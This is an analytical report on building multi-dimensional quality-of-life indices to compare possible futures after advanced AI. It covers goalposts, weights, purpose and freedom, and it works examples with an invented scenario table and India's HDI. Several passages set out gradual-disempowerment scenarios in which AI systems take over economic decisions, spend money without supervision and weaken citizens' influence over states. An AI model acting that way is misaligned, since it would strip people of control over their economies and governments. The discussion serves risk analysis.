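# Multi-dimensional quality-of-life indices for judging futures after advanced AI

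## What a quality-of-life index is, and what it would judge after advanced AI

A quality-of-life index is a number that sums up how well people in a society live. Its builders score the society on several dimensions, such as health, material abundance and personal freedom, and combine the scores with a formula that gives each dimension a weight. Statisticians call any number of this kind a composite index. The best known is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which has combined income, health and education since 1990. *Composite Indices of Development* (Santos and Santos, 2014) cites a survey that by 2008 had already counted 178 composite indicators for ranking or assessing countries.

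These indices score existing countries, but in principle the same method can score possible future societies. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do at least most economically valuable cognitive work, is a strong reason to try. Writers on the subject describe futures ranging from shared wealth to human extinction. Income per head, the most familiar measure, may work worst for these futures.

### Why income per head is not enough

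Income per head became the usual measure of development after the Second World War, when states built up their national accounts. Most of its defenders saw growth as a good enough proxy for the things people care about, not as the point of development. By the early 1970s, as Santos and Santos recount, this view had become hard to defend because thirty years of strong growth had widened divides within countries and failed to reduce poverty. Economists responded with sets of social indicators and, at about the same time, with composite indices meant to be as easy to grasp as income per head.

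The gap has not closed since. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP gives the example of Northern America, where output grew strongly between 2000 and 2020 while healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic. The group credits growth with paying for schools and hospitals, and it does not want to abolish gross domestic product (GDP). But it calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic", because faster productivity growth and mass unemployment could arrive together.

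In Northern America, income and health drifted apart gradually. Advanced AI could go further and break the link that makes income per head informative. Most people get their money by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending.

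Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens when computing power can do all economically valuable work. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of GDP tends to zero. Wages move towards the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, so if a machine can do a day's work for ten dollars of computing, the daily wage moves towards ten dollars. People could still have jobs, though the economy would hardly depend on them. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because it matters too little to future growth for anyone to use computing power on it.

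People could lose control over the economy as well as wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay rich in absolute terms, through capital ownership or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. GDP rises throughout, and the prosperity may hide the shift. In the harsher version, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy in the statistics. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "Hollow Economy" for a similar condition, in which nominal output grows explosively while human agency declines.

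Purpose is harder to put into an economic model, but it depends on work too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that paid work structures people's time and gives them status, company and a sense of contributing. Employment counts and income transfer figures don't measure these benefits.

These are models and arguments about incentives, and nobody has observed the economies they describe. Good outcomes are also possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats "radical shared abundance" as a real opportunity, though not a guaranteed one. The case against income per head requires only that income per head and quality of life could diverge. GDP per head could be the same whether or not people share in the output or have any say over it, so it is a poor way to tell good AI futures from bad ones.

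### How builders make an index

The standard technical guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, some of which concern missing data and presentation. The core of the procedure is six steps, and the Physical Quality of Life Index, which Morris proposed in 1978, is small enough to illustrate most of them.

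1. Choose the dimensions. The builder needs a theory of what the index is about, because every later choice leans on it. Morris wanted to capture basic needs, so he counted survival and basic education and left income out entirely.
2. Pick the indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands for a dimension. Morris used life expectancy, infant mortality and literacy.
3. Normalise. Nobody can add years of life to a percentage of readers, so the builder converts each indicator to a common scale, usually 0 to 1. This requires a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, the goalposts, which become 0 and 1.
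4. Set the weights. A weight fixes how much a dimension counts. An index that Harbison and Myers published in 1964 added secondary-school enrolment to university-level enrolment, with the latter multiplied by five.
5. Combine. The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the weighted scores into one number. Morris took the arithmetic mean. A builder can also take a geometric mean, or simply the lowest score, and the choice governs how far a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another.
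6. Test. The builder changes the indicators, the scaling, the weights and the formula, and checks whether the ranking survives.

Santos and Santos compress steps 2 to 5 into one expression:

$$I = \varphi\big(w_j \, \eta(A_j)\big)$$

The formula is read from the inside out. *A<sub>j</sub>* is the society's result on indicator *j*, usually an average over its people. The function *η* normalises that result, *w<sub>j</sub>* is its weight (the weights add up to 1), and *φ* is the rule for combining all the indicators. Because the averaging over people comes first, someone building an index can take health data from one source and literacy data from another, but the index does not show whether the people in poor health are also the ones who cannot read.

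Step 2 is difficult for a future society because there is nothing to measure. Whoever scores the society has to take the numbers from a forecast, a model or a story, so the index depends more on the theory in step 1 and the testing in step 6. The handbook acknowledges that even for existing countries, building an index depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules.

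### Index or dashboard

A builder can also publish the scores side by side as a dashboard, without weighting or combining them. The UN expert group proposes one with 31 indicators, grouped under foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet), current well-being, equity and inclusion, and sustainability and resilience. A government can use the dashboard to see where the country is failing and act there.

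A government cannot tell from a dashboard whether the country is better off overall when one indicator rises and another falls. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges this weakness, and grants that GDP's narrowness is also its strength, because a single figure is easy to communicate and compare. The group therefore recommends developing a small number of headline indices to go with the dashboard. Its members deliberated at length but could not agree on which ones, so they offered two illustrations instead. One adjusts household income for inequality. The other goes further and reduces the income figure when health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark.

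The OECD handbook describes an old disagreement between "aggregators", who hold that a summary number can capture something real and wins the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. The handbook does not take a side. The non-aggregators have a point about weights, but someone who looks at a dashboard and concludes that one society is better than another has still weighed the dimensions against each other, privately and with weights nobody can check. An explicit index at least makes these trade-offs public, as the UN group observes.

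A bigger worry for AI futures is that composite indices may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, which the handbook lists among their drawbacks. A future could be excellent on most dimensions and intolerable on one, and a single number may not show this.

### Three accounts of well-being

An index and a dashboard both require someone to decide what to score. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes philosophers' three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, well-being depends on how good or bad a person's conscious experiences are. According to preference-satisfactionism, it depends on whether the person gets what they want, in some sense of wanting. On the objective list view, some things are good for a person in their own right, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

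Index builders have mostly been able to avoid deciding whether well-being consists of good experiences, satisfied desires or objective goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that we usually help people by giving them money, education or health, which are useful for almost anything. A person with more of these tends to feel better, get more of what she wants and have more room for friendship and learning. The objective goods that people say they want also mostly seem to improve their experience. A health score can therefore stand for well-being on all three accounts.

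Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement a contingent fact about the present world, and they expect it to fail for a civilisation that can design its own minds. It could create beings who live in permanent bliss without knowledge, friends or autonomy. A hedonist would consider this a great success, but an objective-list theorist would consider it the loss of almost everything worth having. The civilisation could also create beings whose every preference is satisfied but who have little positive experience.

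The accounts could begin to yield different judgments well before anyone designs a mind, because wants are easier to shape than minds. Ruan notes that AI systems can recommend and persuade while responding to people's choices, so a system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. A high score for satisfied preferences would then be weak evidence of a good life, unless satisfying a want is good regardless of where the want came from. Reported life satisfaction has a similar problem if the same systems influence what people expect from life.

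So an index for judging futures after advanced AI has to take a position on what is good in itself, which an index of today's countries can leave vague. For instance, counting freedom as a separate dimension treats it as good beyond the pleasant experiences it leads to, so a strict hedonist would not do this.

### The outcomes, and an invented example

Research on building indices and research on where AI might lead are both now well developed, but they have seldom drawn on each other. Economists usually compare AI futures by aggregate welfare. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this for scenarios ranging from extinction to "cornucopia", in which an AI with goals aligned to human flourishing runs a fast-growing automated economy. They find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a low risk of catastrophe. Ruan objects to models of growth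 and risk that define the social objective only as consumption, aggregate utility or survival, because they don't specify what a good life after advanced AI would contain.

Proposals to apply well-being indices to AI are recent. The most direct is *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), which sets out a framework called Flourishing Metrics. Flourishing here means a condition in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the setting they live in. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights on data or tried the framework in the field.

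Terms for these outcomes vary between writers. In this report, utopia means a future in which people exist and life is very good on every dimension counted. This is a lower standard than Moorhouse and MacAskill's "eutopia", which must reach at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. Dystopia means a future in which people survive but at least one vital dimension stays very bad. Extinction means that no humans are left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, because humanity is not extinct if even a small population survives, and an argument that AI could cause serious harm does not by itself show that it could cause extinction.

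Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Kulveit and colleagues hold that people who had lost the power to direct economic resources would have suffered an enormous loss of potential, even if their lives were no worse than lives today. On this view, a society could score well on any ordinary quality-of-life index and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

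The table below compares five cases: the world as it is, three futures with people, and one future without people. All the numbers are invented. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Case | Abundance | Health | Purpose | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shared abundance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Plenty without purpose | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
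| Comfort without freedom | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Extinction | – | – | – | – |

In Plenty without purpose, people are rich, healthy and free, but few of them find much point in any of it. In Comfort without freedom, they have the best material care but almost no say over their own lives. The extinction row has dashes because there are no lives to score. A zero would mean that people were living lives as bad as the scale allows.

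As it stands, the table is a dashboard, and without weights a reader can rank only one of the six pairs formed by the four inhabited cases. Shared abundance scores higher than today's world on all four dimensions, so anyone who accepts the scores and cares only about those dimensions must prefer it. In the other five pairs, each society scores higher on at least one dimension, so the ranking depends on how the builder scales, weights and combines the scores.

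## Choosing the dimensions

The invented example scores four dimensions. Removing one can settle a comparison that the full table leaves open, before anyone sets weights, because it leaves out the winner's main fault. Without the purpose column, Plenty without purpose scores at least as high as Shared abundance on every remaining dimension. Without the freedom column, Comfort without freedom scores at least as high as Plenty without purpose on every remaining dimension.

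### Where lists come from

Some lists start from a philosophical view of what matters in a life. The economist Amartya Sen proposed the capability approach in a 1979 lecture, and it later shaped the Human Development Index. Sen distinguishes functionings from capabilities. Functionings are what a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, and capabilities are the functionings she could achieve if she chose. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but Sen considers her much better off because she could eat.

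Sen preferred capabilities to income because people need different amounts of money to reach the same functioning. For example, a wheelchair user may have to spend far more than her neighbour to get around town. He also preferred capabilities to satisfaction, which can mislead because people who have long lived with hardship often lower their expectations and report that they are content.

Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. He thought the right list depended on its use and that the public should argue it out. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagreed and named ten central capabilities:

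- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and revise a plan of life
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum wants every person to reach a threshold on all ten capabilities, and she holds that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

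Dimensions can also be chosen through public consultation. When the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP consulted widely on its dashboard, participants wanted a small set of indicators that built on existing statistics, and many warned against indicators that were politically sensitive or methodologically contested. Consultation gives the resulting list some legitimacy, but it also favours dimensions that nobody objects to.

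Researchers can also survey people about what a good life contains. *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health* reports a survey in five nations in which people chose and ranked the statements they thought best reflected flourishing. No indicator won a majority. A sense of worth, good sleep and freedom from excessive worry were among the top ten, and responses differed little between nations. The statements came from existing measures, so respondents chose among things researchers had already thought of.

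In practice, the choice of dimensions depends heavily on what data are available. The UN group preferred indicators that countries already publish regularly, and took nearly half of its 31 from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states adopted in 2015. Several of the indicators are still published two to four years late. When more data are available, the list can be long. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 measures, seven of them headline measures.

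Scoring an imagined society does not depend on available statistics, so the index can include dimensions that no statistical office measures. Anyone who copies an existing list also copies its gaps, some of which may exist only because data were missing.

### Three tests for a list

A list should be complete, should avoid counting the same thing twice, and should keep ends apart from means.

Nobody can prove that a list of dimensions is complete. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Global Flourishing Study* that no assessment will measure all of flourishing and that there is no unique way to divide it up. A more workable test is to imagine a future that seems clearly bad and check whether at least one dimension scores low. If every score is high, either the list lacks a dimension or the future is not as bad as it seemed.

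Double counting gives extra weight to whatever appears twice. In the invented example, a plain average of the four scores is 0.85 for Shared abundance and 0.75 for Plenty without purpose. Suppose a builder replaces abundance with six entries (income, wealth, housing, energy, transport and computing power) and each society gets its old abundance score on all six. The averages become 0.88 for Shared abundance and 0.89 for Plenty without purpose, so the ranking reverses even though neither society has changed.

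Correlation between dimensions is a warning sign of double counting, but not proof. VanderWeele and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha for their 12 questions that ranges from 0.77 in Kenya to 0.96 in Hong Kong. This statistic approaches 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others, so the answers overlap a good deal. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* sets out to examine what each of the 12 components contributes on its own, with the initial hypothesis that all of them are positively related. Health and happiness may rise and fall together today and still be different goods. For AI futures, the important question is whether they could diverge. Advanced technology makes this easier to imagine, since a drug could keep people cheerful while their health declined.

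An index that counts both a means and the end it serves, such as schooling and the knowledge it produces, counts the same benefit twice. The UN group deals with this by limiting the dashboard to outcomes and leaving out what it calls enablers, such as research capacity and effective governance.

Money is the hardest dimension to decide on. VanderWeele and colleagues note that some writers treat it as a cause of well-being and others as part of it, so they publish results with and without two questions about financial worry. Adding these to the other ten questions moves India down from twelfth to nineteenth of 22 countries and Sweden up from eighteenth to thirteenth. The researchers warn against reading these averages as a ranking, because people use the response scale differently across languages and cultures. But the shifts come only from the choice of dimensions, since the respondents and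 their other answers are the same.

### Four lists compared

The OECD's framework, which grew out of its 2011 Better Life Initiative, compares living conditions between countries on eleven dimensions. Its online index lets users choose their own weights. VanderWeele's measure is for individuals and consists of 12 questions across six domains, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The Global Flourishing Study put these questions to nationally representative samples totaling 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, mostly in 2023.

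IEEE 7010 is the only one of the four that engineers and social scientists wrote specifically for AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, published it in 2020 as a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard and stronger than a guide. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that drafted it, describe it in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation that follows it starts by asking what its AI system is for, who uses it, who else it might affect, and what good and harm are likely. It then asks users and other affected people similar questions, for example in interviews and focus groups. Next, it builds a dashboard of well-being indicators, recording the source of each one and the reason for including it, and collects data before and after people start using the system. Schiff and colleagues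 count twelve domains in IEEE 7010 but name eleven.

The UN group's report, from May 2026, is the newest. Its dashboard divides current well-being into eight domains. The group chose domains that have strong empirical backing, that appear consistently in other well-being exercises and that policy can influence. According to the United Nations, member states began informal consultations on the report in May and were still discussing the scope of the intergovernmental process at the end of June.

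| List | Dimensions | Abundance | Purpose | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Income and wealth; work and job quality; housing; health; knowledge and skills; environment; subjective well-being; safety; work-life balance; social connections; civic engagement | Income, wealth and housing | No dimension of its own | Civic engagement |
| VanderWeele and colleagues | Happiness; health; meaning; character; relationships; financial security | Worry about expenses, safety, food and housing | Two questions | None |
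| IEEE 7010, as Schiff and colleagues list it | Affect; community; culture; education; economy; environment; health; human settlements; government; psychological well-being; work | Economy and human settlements | No domain of its own | Government |
| UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP | Living standards and work; health; education; safety; how people rate their own lives; social ties; how well institutions work; state of the environment | Household disposable income | None | Discrimination and partner violence, but no indicator of political freedom |

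All four lists cover health, social ties and some form of material security, but none has separate dimensions for both purpose and freedom. VanderWeele's measure lacks one for freedom, so it could give Comfort without freedom a good score. The UN dashboard lacks one for purpose, so it could give Plenty without purpose a good score. These gaps matter less for comparing existing countries, where a society that fails badly on one dimension usually shows some damage on others, than for judging futures in which one dimension could collapse while the rest stay high.

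The UN dashboard also has the opposite problem. It includes the rate of labour underutilisation and the share of young people not in education, employment or training, which are both bad signs in an economy where people live on wages. If AI did nearly all the work and everyone shared in the output, both figures could be very high while people lived well. The group says it counts work partly for the income and partly for the dignity and self-realisation that work provides. Anyone scoring a future with little paid work would have to score dignity and self-realisation directly.

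### Abundance

Abundance here means secure access to the goods and services people need and want. Statisticians usually measure it with household disposable income, adjusted for prices. VanderWeele's two questions measure only how often people worry about living expenses and about safety, food or housing. These measures can give different results, since a household with a high income may worry constantly if that income comes from an insecure job or from a payment the government could withdraw.

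AI could make some goods nearly free and leave others as scarce as before. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which thinking is cheap and engaging virtual worlds are plentiful, while AI systems and people compete for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a woman earns $100 a week and spends half on things AI can make cheaply and half on rent. The cost of those things falls by 90%, to $5, and her rent doubles to $100. The same purchases now cost $105, so she can't afford them unless her income has risen.

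Other goods are scarce by definition. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in 1976. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth, and only a few houses can have the best view in a city. When everyone's income doubles, people bid twice as much for the same houses and the same places at elite schools. A score of 1.0 for abundance can therefore mean at most that nobody lacks anything that society can produce more of.

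Attention is partly positional. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people cannot get limitless affection and patience from other humans, and that AI systems can readily supply something similar. A lonely person might gain a great deal from this. But a musician who wants a human audience, or a grandmother who wants her grandson to visit, still competes for a limited number of human hours. AI entertainment competes for those hours too, so human attention could become harder to get even as other things become easier to get.

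These scarcities affect how much weight the abundance score should get in choosing between futures. Once basic needs are secure, much of what people still compete for is rank, place and each other's time, and higher output is weak evidence that they have more of any of these.

### Purpose

A person has purpose when she has aims that she finds worth pursuing and that give her reasons to act. VanderWeele's measure has two questions about purpose. People rate the extent to which they feel the things they do are worthwhile, and how far they agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life." Their answers measure the feeling of having a purpose, but not whether anything actually depends on what they do.

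In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where the feeling and the fact could be completely separate. He assumes that technology has solved every practical problem and that people govern themselves well, and he distinguishes two stages of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work, but people still have other reasons to exert themselves, since they have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn. In deep redundancy, these reasons disappear as well, because almost nothing a person does is necessary for getting the results she wants. A drug keeps people fit, a device puts knowledge straight into the brain, and an AI system predicts what a person would like to buy better than she can. Even raising children loses part of its point if machines would do it better.

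Bostrom has several replies to the worry that life in such a world would be empty:

- People could feel intense and lasting pleasure, because the same technology could remove boredom.
- Their experience could also be rich in content, such as the appreciation of beauty or the understanding of deep truths.
- They could do things for their own sake, as people already do when they dance.
- They could set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet. A golfer does not simply want the ball in the hole. She wants to get it there with a club and within the rules, and no machine can do that for her.
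- They could have purposes because of other people and traditions. If a friend wants you to write her a poem yourself, a better poem by a machine does not give her what she wants.

The first two replies offer other goods in place of purpose, so someone who scores purpose separately would still mark the society down. Self-chosen goals do restore a kind of purpose, but a critic can answer that they are arbitrary, since the golfer could drop the game tomorrow and nobody would be worse off. The appeal to other people is harder to dismiss, because the friend's wish is real and would go unmet if you did nothing. The disagreement is about whether a purpose has to meet a need that exists independently of human wishes. If it does, deep redundancy leaves very little purpose, but if other people's wishes are enough, purpose can survive in any world where people still care what others do.

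No society has reached even shallow redundancy, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from comparing rich and poor countries. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, used Gallup World Poll data from 132 nations on whether people felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich nations were more satisfied with their lives but had less sense of meaning, partly because they were less religious. In the Global Flourishing Study, people also reported less meaning in countries with higher GDP per head. VanderWeele and colleagues call the pattern striking but do not claim that growth lowers meaning. They think declining religiosity may explain much of it.

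These findings support scoring purpose separately. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compares two common survey questions, one on satisfaction and one that asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Life satisfaction may summarize flourishing better than the ladder does, but it is still a poor substitute for purpose if satisfaction and purpose move in opposite directions as countries get richer. The findings are much weaker as a forecast, because they compare countries at one point in time, and in all of these countries, rich or poor, most people still depend on human work.

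Comparing people with and without jobs bears more directly on the question. Across the 22 countries, unemployed people who were looking for work averaged 6.51 on the full flourishing measure, against 7.20 for employees. Retired people averaged 7.32, so people without paid work do not always fare worse. The gap between the employed and the unemployed was 1.50 points in the United States and only 0.09 in Kenya. It may matter more whether people want a job and whether their society expects them to have one. These are raw averages for flourishing as a whole, and retired people are also older, which goes with higher scores in many countries. Still, they give some reason to doubt that the end of work would by itself lower purpose to the 0.2 it has in Plenty without purpose.

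The builder of an index has to decide whether its purpose score should measure how purposeful people feel or whether what they do matters to someone. The survey questions are adequate as long as feelings of purpose mostly come from doing things that matter to someone. If a drug or a persuasive AI system could produce the feeling directly, everybody could answer 10 to both questions whether or not they did such things. A builder who thinks that world would lack something needs another indicator, such as how often other people rely on what a person does.

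### Freedom

Freedom can mean that nobody stops people from living as they choose, or that people have real influence over how their society is run. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin observed in 1958 that these are separate questions, because a tolerant despot could leave his subjects a wide area of personal liberty while giving them no say in government.

The main indices measure different kinds of freedom. The Human Freedom Index, from the Cato Institute and the Fraser Institute, rates countries on personal and economic freedom, defined as the absence of coercion. Freedom House, a US organisation, gives each country up to 60 points for civil liberties and up to 40 for political rights. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks country experts to code hundreds of features of political life and builds several indices of democracy from their answers.

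Citizens' own answers can differ from expert ratings. In the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesia had the highest average of the 22 countries on both freedom and whether people felt they had a political voice. Relative to other countries, political voice was one of India's strongest indicators and one of Sweden's weakest. Yet V-Dem's experts have long placed Sweden near the top for democracy, and V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2021. The contrast may arise partly because people in different cultures use response scales differently. Expectations may matter too, since a Swede who expects to be heard may mark her country down for lapses that someone elsewhere would not notice. In either case, whether people feel they have a political voice is a poor measure of whether they have one.

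This is a serious problem for measuring freedom after advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence gradually while living well. They say states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because states have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Rulers have therefore had to educate people and keep them reasonably content. They point to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems produced most of the taxable wealth and did most of the work of administration, policing and defence, every state could resemble an oil state. Protest would also lose its force, since the authorities could predict it and would no longer need officers who might refuse orders.

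Life in such a state could look very good for a time. Kulveit and colleagues expect lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue, but votes would have less and less effect as politicians increasingly relied on AI systems to recommend, draft and interpret laws.

Most indicators on the UN dashboard would improve in this scenario. The dashboard measures the quality of institutions by the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services, institutional capital by confidence in the civil service, and security by homicides and whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. A highly automated state could score well on all of these while its citizens lost control of it. Democracy indices would detect this loss better, but they could also detect it late if the formal institutions survived and only lost their influence.

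Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators that would show the change more directly. Their economic indicators include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that humans create. These indicators measure AI systems' role in decisions, which is only a proxy for human influence. For example, a person who tells an AI system exactly what to buy and then lets it shop still controls how her money is spent.

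The scenario is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, argues that they all assume both uninterrupted technological progress and gradual human disempowerment. A long halt in AI progress, or a political reaction while people still had influence, would change the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that politics would correct the economy. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, they argue, people become dependent on the state while it stops depending on them.

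If their account is even roughly right, influence belongs on the list for two reasons. Many people value having a say for its own sake. Influence also protects the other dimensions, because people who have lost it cannot defend their income or health care if the systems that provide them change. So the 0.05 for freedom in Comfort without freedom is also a reason to doubt that the two scores of 1.0 beside it would last.

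### What people want from AI

Surveys about AI give some idea of which dimensions people would want in an index. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 what role, if any, AI should play in various activities. About three quarters wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and two thirds wanted the same for developing new medicines. About two thirds said AI should play no role at all in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said so about advising people on their faith.

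Pew also asked whether AI would improve or worsen certain human abilities. Half of respondents expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. The figures for creative thinking were 53% and 16%. About six in ten said they want more control over how AI is used in their lives.

The survey answers are consistent with a list of dimensions that goes beyond abundance and health. Respondents welcomed AI where it produces something useful and mostly rejected it where human involvement seems to be what matters. But the survey covered only one country, and its questions were about AI as people knew it in 2025. Respondents also did not have to say how much medical progress they would give up to keep AI out of matters of faith or love, so the results are useful for choosing dimensions but not for ranking them.

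### Whose idea of a good life?

Critics object that any such list imposes one culture's idea of the good life on everyone else. The charge has some force against all four lists. Most research on well-being comes from Western countries. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about the loss of freedom, acknowledge that many cultures in history would have found it wrong or incomprehensible to treat individual freedom as a central source of meaning, as the modern West does. A secular list can also favor one view of the good life. VanderWeele and colleagues left spiritual well-being out of their composite measure because the world's religions disagree about what it is. Yet people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 for flourishing, against 6.86 for those who never attended.

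Better evidence can answer part of the objection. According to *Cohort update*, the Global Flourishing Study recruited representative samples in 22 countries, partly in response to complaints that well-being research relied too much on Western, educated and rich populations. A five-nation study found that people ranked the signs of flourishing in much the same way across nations, and that no sign had majority support. On that evidence, people disagree about the good life at least as much within nations as between them.

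The capability approach offers a more principled reply. An index that scores what people are able to do lets them choose whether to do it. A monk who is able to eat well can still fast, and a member of a religious community can have the right to vote and never use it. Nussbaum also keeps her ten capabilities general so that each society can fill them in differently. This reply works best against critics who fear that a list will push everyone into the same way of life.

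The reply is less successful against someone who rejects the value of choice. A community that prizes obedience may not want its children to have the option of leaving, but the capability approach favors giving them that option. The reply also works better for some dimensions than for others. In Plenty without purpose, people are free, healthy and rich, so they have every opportunity to find a purpose, but most don't find one. An index that scores only opportunities may miss this failure. To capture it, a builder has to score how people's lives actually turn out, and then once again faces the charge of imposing an ideal.

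Leaving out contested dimensions does not solve the problem. VanderWeele and colleagues limited their composite measure to individual aspects of life because, they explain, cultures agree more about these than about the right kind of community or government. This is sensible for a survey of 22 countries, but it means the measure has no dimension for freedom, so a society whose people are comfortable but have no say could score highly.

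## Putting the dimensions on a common scale

The invented example needed no normalisation because its scores already ran from 0 to 1. For a real index, somebody has to decide what counts as 0 and 1 on each dimension, and that choice can change the ranking even if the weights stay the same.

### Goalposts, standard scores and ranks

The usual method measures how far a society has come from the lower goalpost to the upper one:

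$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The distance between the goalposts determines how much each unit adds to a dimension's score. If life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, one more year adds 1/65, or about 0.015. If the builder moves the upper goalpost to 150, the same year adds half as much. Health then has half its former effect on the index, although its official weight hasn't changed.

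Goalposts can also reflect a view of what is fair or natural. Besides the Human Development Index, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes an index that compares women with men. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), its life expectancy goalposts are 22.5 and 87.5 years for women and 17.5 and 82.5 for men, to allow for women's five-year biological advantage. In Ecuador, women live to 80.1 on average and men to 74.7, but their health scores are almost equal, at 0.887 and 0.879. With common goalposts of 20 and 85, the scores would be 0.92 and 0.84. If medicine could one day close the gap, the index's builders would have to decide whether men's shorter lives should still count as equal health.

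A second method, the standard score, uses no goalposts. It divides a society's distance from the group average by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group is spread. In the invented example, moving from today's world to Comfort without freedom raises health by 0.4 and lowers freedom by 0.45. The four inhabited cases have a standard deviation of 0.15 on health and 0.33 on freedom, so in standard scores the gain is 2.7 and the loss is 1.4. The health gain now counts for about twice as much as the loss of freedom. This happens because the cases differ more on freedom than on health, mainly due to the collapse of freedom in one of them.

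Ranks discard even more information. Suppose the builder gives the lowest society on each dimension 1 point, the next 2 and so on, splits the points for ties, and adds them up. Shared abundance gets 11.5 points, Plenty without purpose 11, Comfort without freedom 10.5 and today's world 7. The first three are almost level because a freedom score of 0.05 earns the same last-place point that 0.45 would have.

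Ranks also depend on which other societies are in the comparison. If we add a fifth future that scores 0.95 for abundance, 0.9 for health, 0.1 for purpose and 0.85 for freedom, Plenty without purpose now has 14.5 points, Comfort without freedom 13.5 and Shared abundance 13. The best of the three has dropped to last among them, although none of them has changed and the fifth future gets only 11 points. This is a serious defect for judging AI futures, because the list of scenarios depends on what writers have happened to imagine.

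### The Human Development Index, worked through

The Human Development Index uses fixed goalposts. It has three dimensions but four indicators, because education is measured by both the years of schooling a child starting school can expect and the average years completed by adults aged 25 and over. Income is gross national income (GNI) per head, adjusted for price differences between countries. The table applies the goalposts in the 2025 technical notes to India's figures from the 2026 report, as given in ETV Bharat's *India Enters High Human Development Category For 1st Time* (2026).

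| Indicator | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost | India, 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 72.5 years | 0.808 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 13 | 0.722 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 7.3 | 0.487 |
| GNI per head, in 2021 dollars | $100 | $75,000 | $10,332 | 0.701 |

The two schooling scores average 0.604. UNDP then takes the geometric mean of the three dimensions, a formula it adopted in 2010 and whose implied trade-offs the economist Martin Ravallion has criticised:

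$$\text{HDI} = (0.808 \times 0.604 \times 0.701)^{1/3} \approx 0.699$$

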